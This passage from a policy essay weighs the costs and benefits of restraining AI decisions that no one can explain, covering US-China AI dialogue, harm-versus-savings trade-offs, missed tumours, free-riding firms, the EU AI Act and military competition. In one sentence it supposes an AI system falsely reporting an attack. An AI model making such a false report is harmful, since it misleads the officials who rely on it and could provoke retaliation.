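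Four days earlier, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. Neither commits the two countries to limit what they build or use, and neither involves inspections. The channel could still help if an AI system falsely reports an attack, as in Critch's story, provided officials use it to ask what happened before they retaliate.

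These agreements might reduce the fear of a race, but they do little where a company gains from acting on AI decisions it can't explain, regardless of what its rivals do. Companies that want a stricter agreement may also need the government's help, since competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

### What restraint costs

Restricting opaque actions can leave society worse off, even when every rival complies. In the two-firm game, a ban prevents 8 in harm but eliminates 3 in cost savings. If the harm were only 2, the ban would cause a net loss of 1.

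The people who lose the benefit may not be the ones the rule protects. In the earlier tumour example, the opaque system found five more in every 100. If a country's patients have 10,000 tumours a year and the government makes hospitals wait two years for an explanation, the hospitals will miss 1,000 tumours that the opaque system would have found. The delay might still be justified if the system could do serious harm that its trials had missed, but the government should count both that possible harm and the missed tumours.

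Firms can also gain by staying out of an agreement that others join. If nine firms stop acting on AI decisions that no one can explain and a tenth continues, the tenth can take customers from the others, and some of the harm continues there. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this by covering foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and systems whose output is used there. A foreign bank that assesses European borrowers can't avoid the rules by running its computers abroad. But the Act can't protect a European company that competes in Asia against firms with no such rules.

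States have even less protection from this pressure. An army that waits for explanations may lose to one that doesn't, so it needs some assurance that its enemy is waiting too. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would have to question a commander to find out whether she understood the plan she approved, and few armies would let a rival do that.
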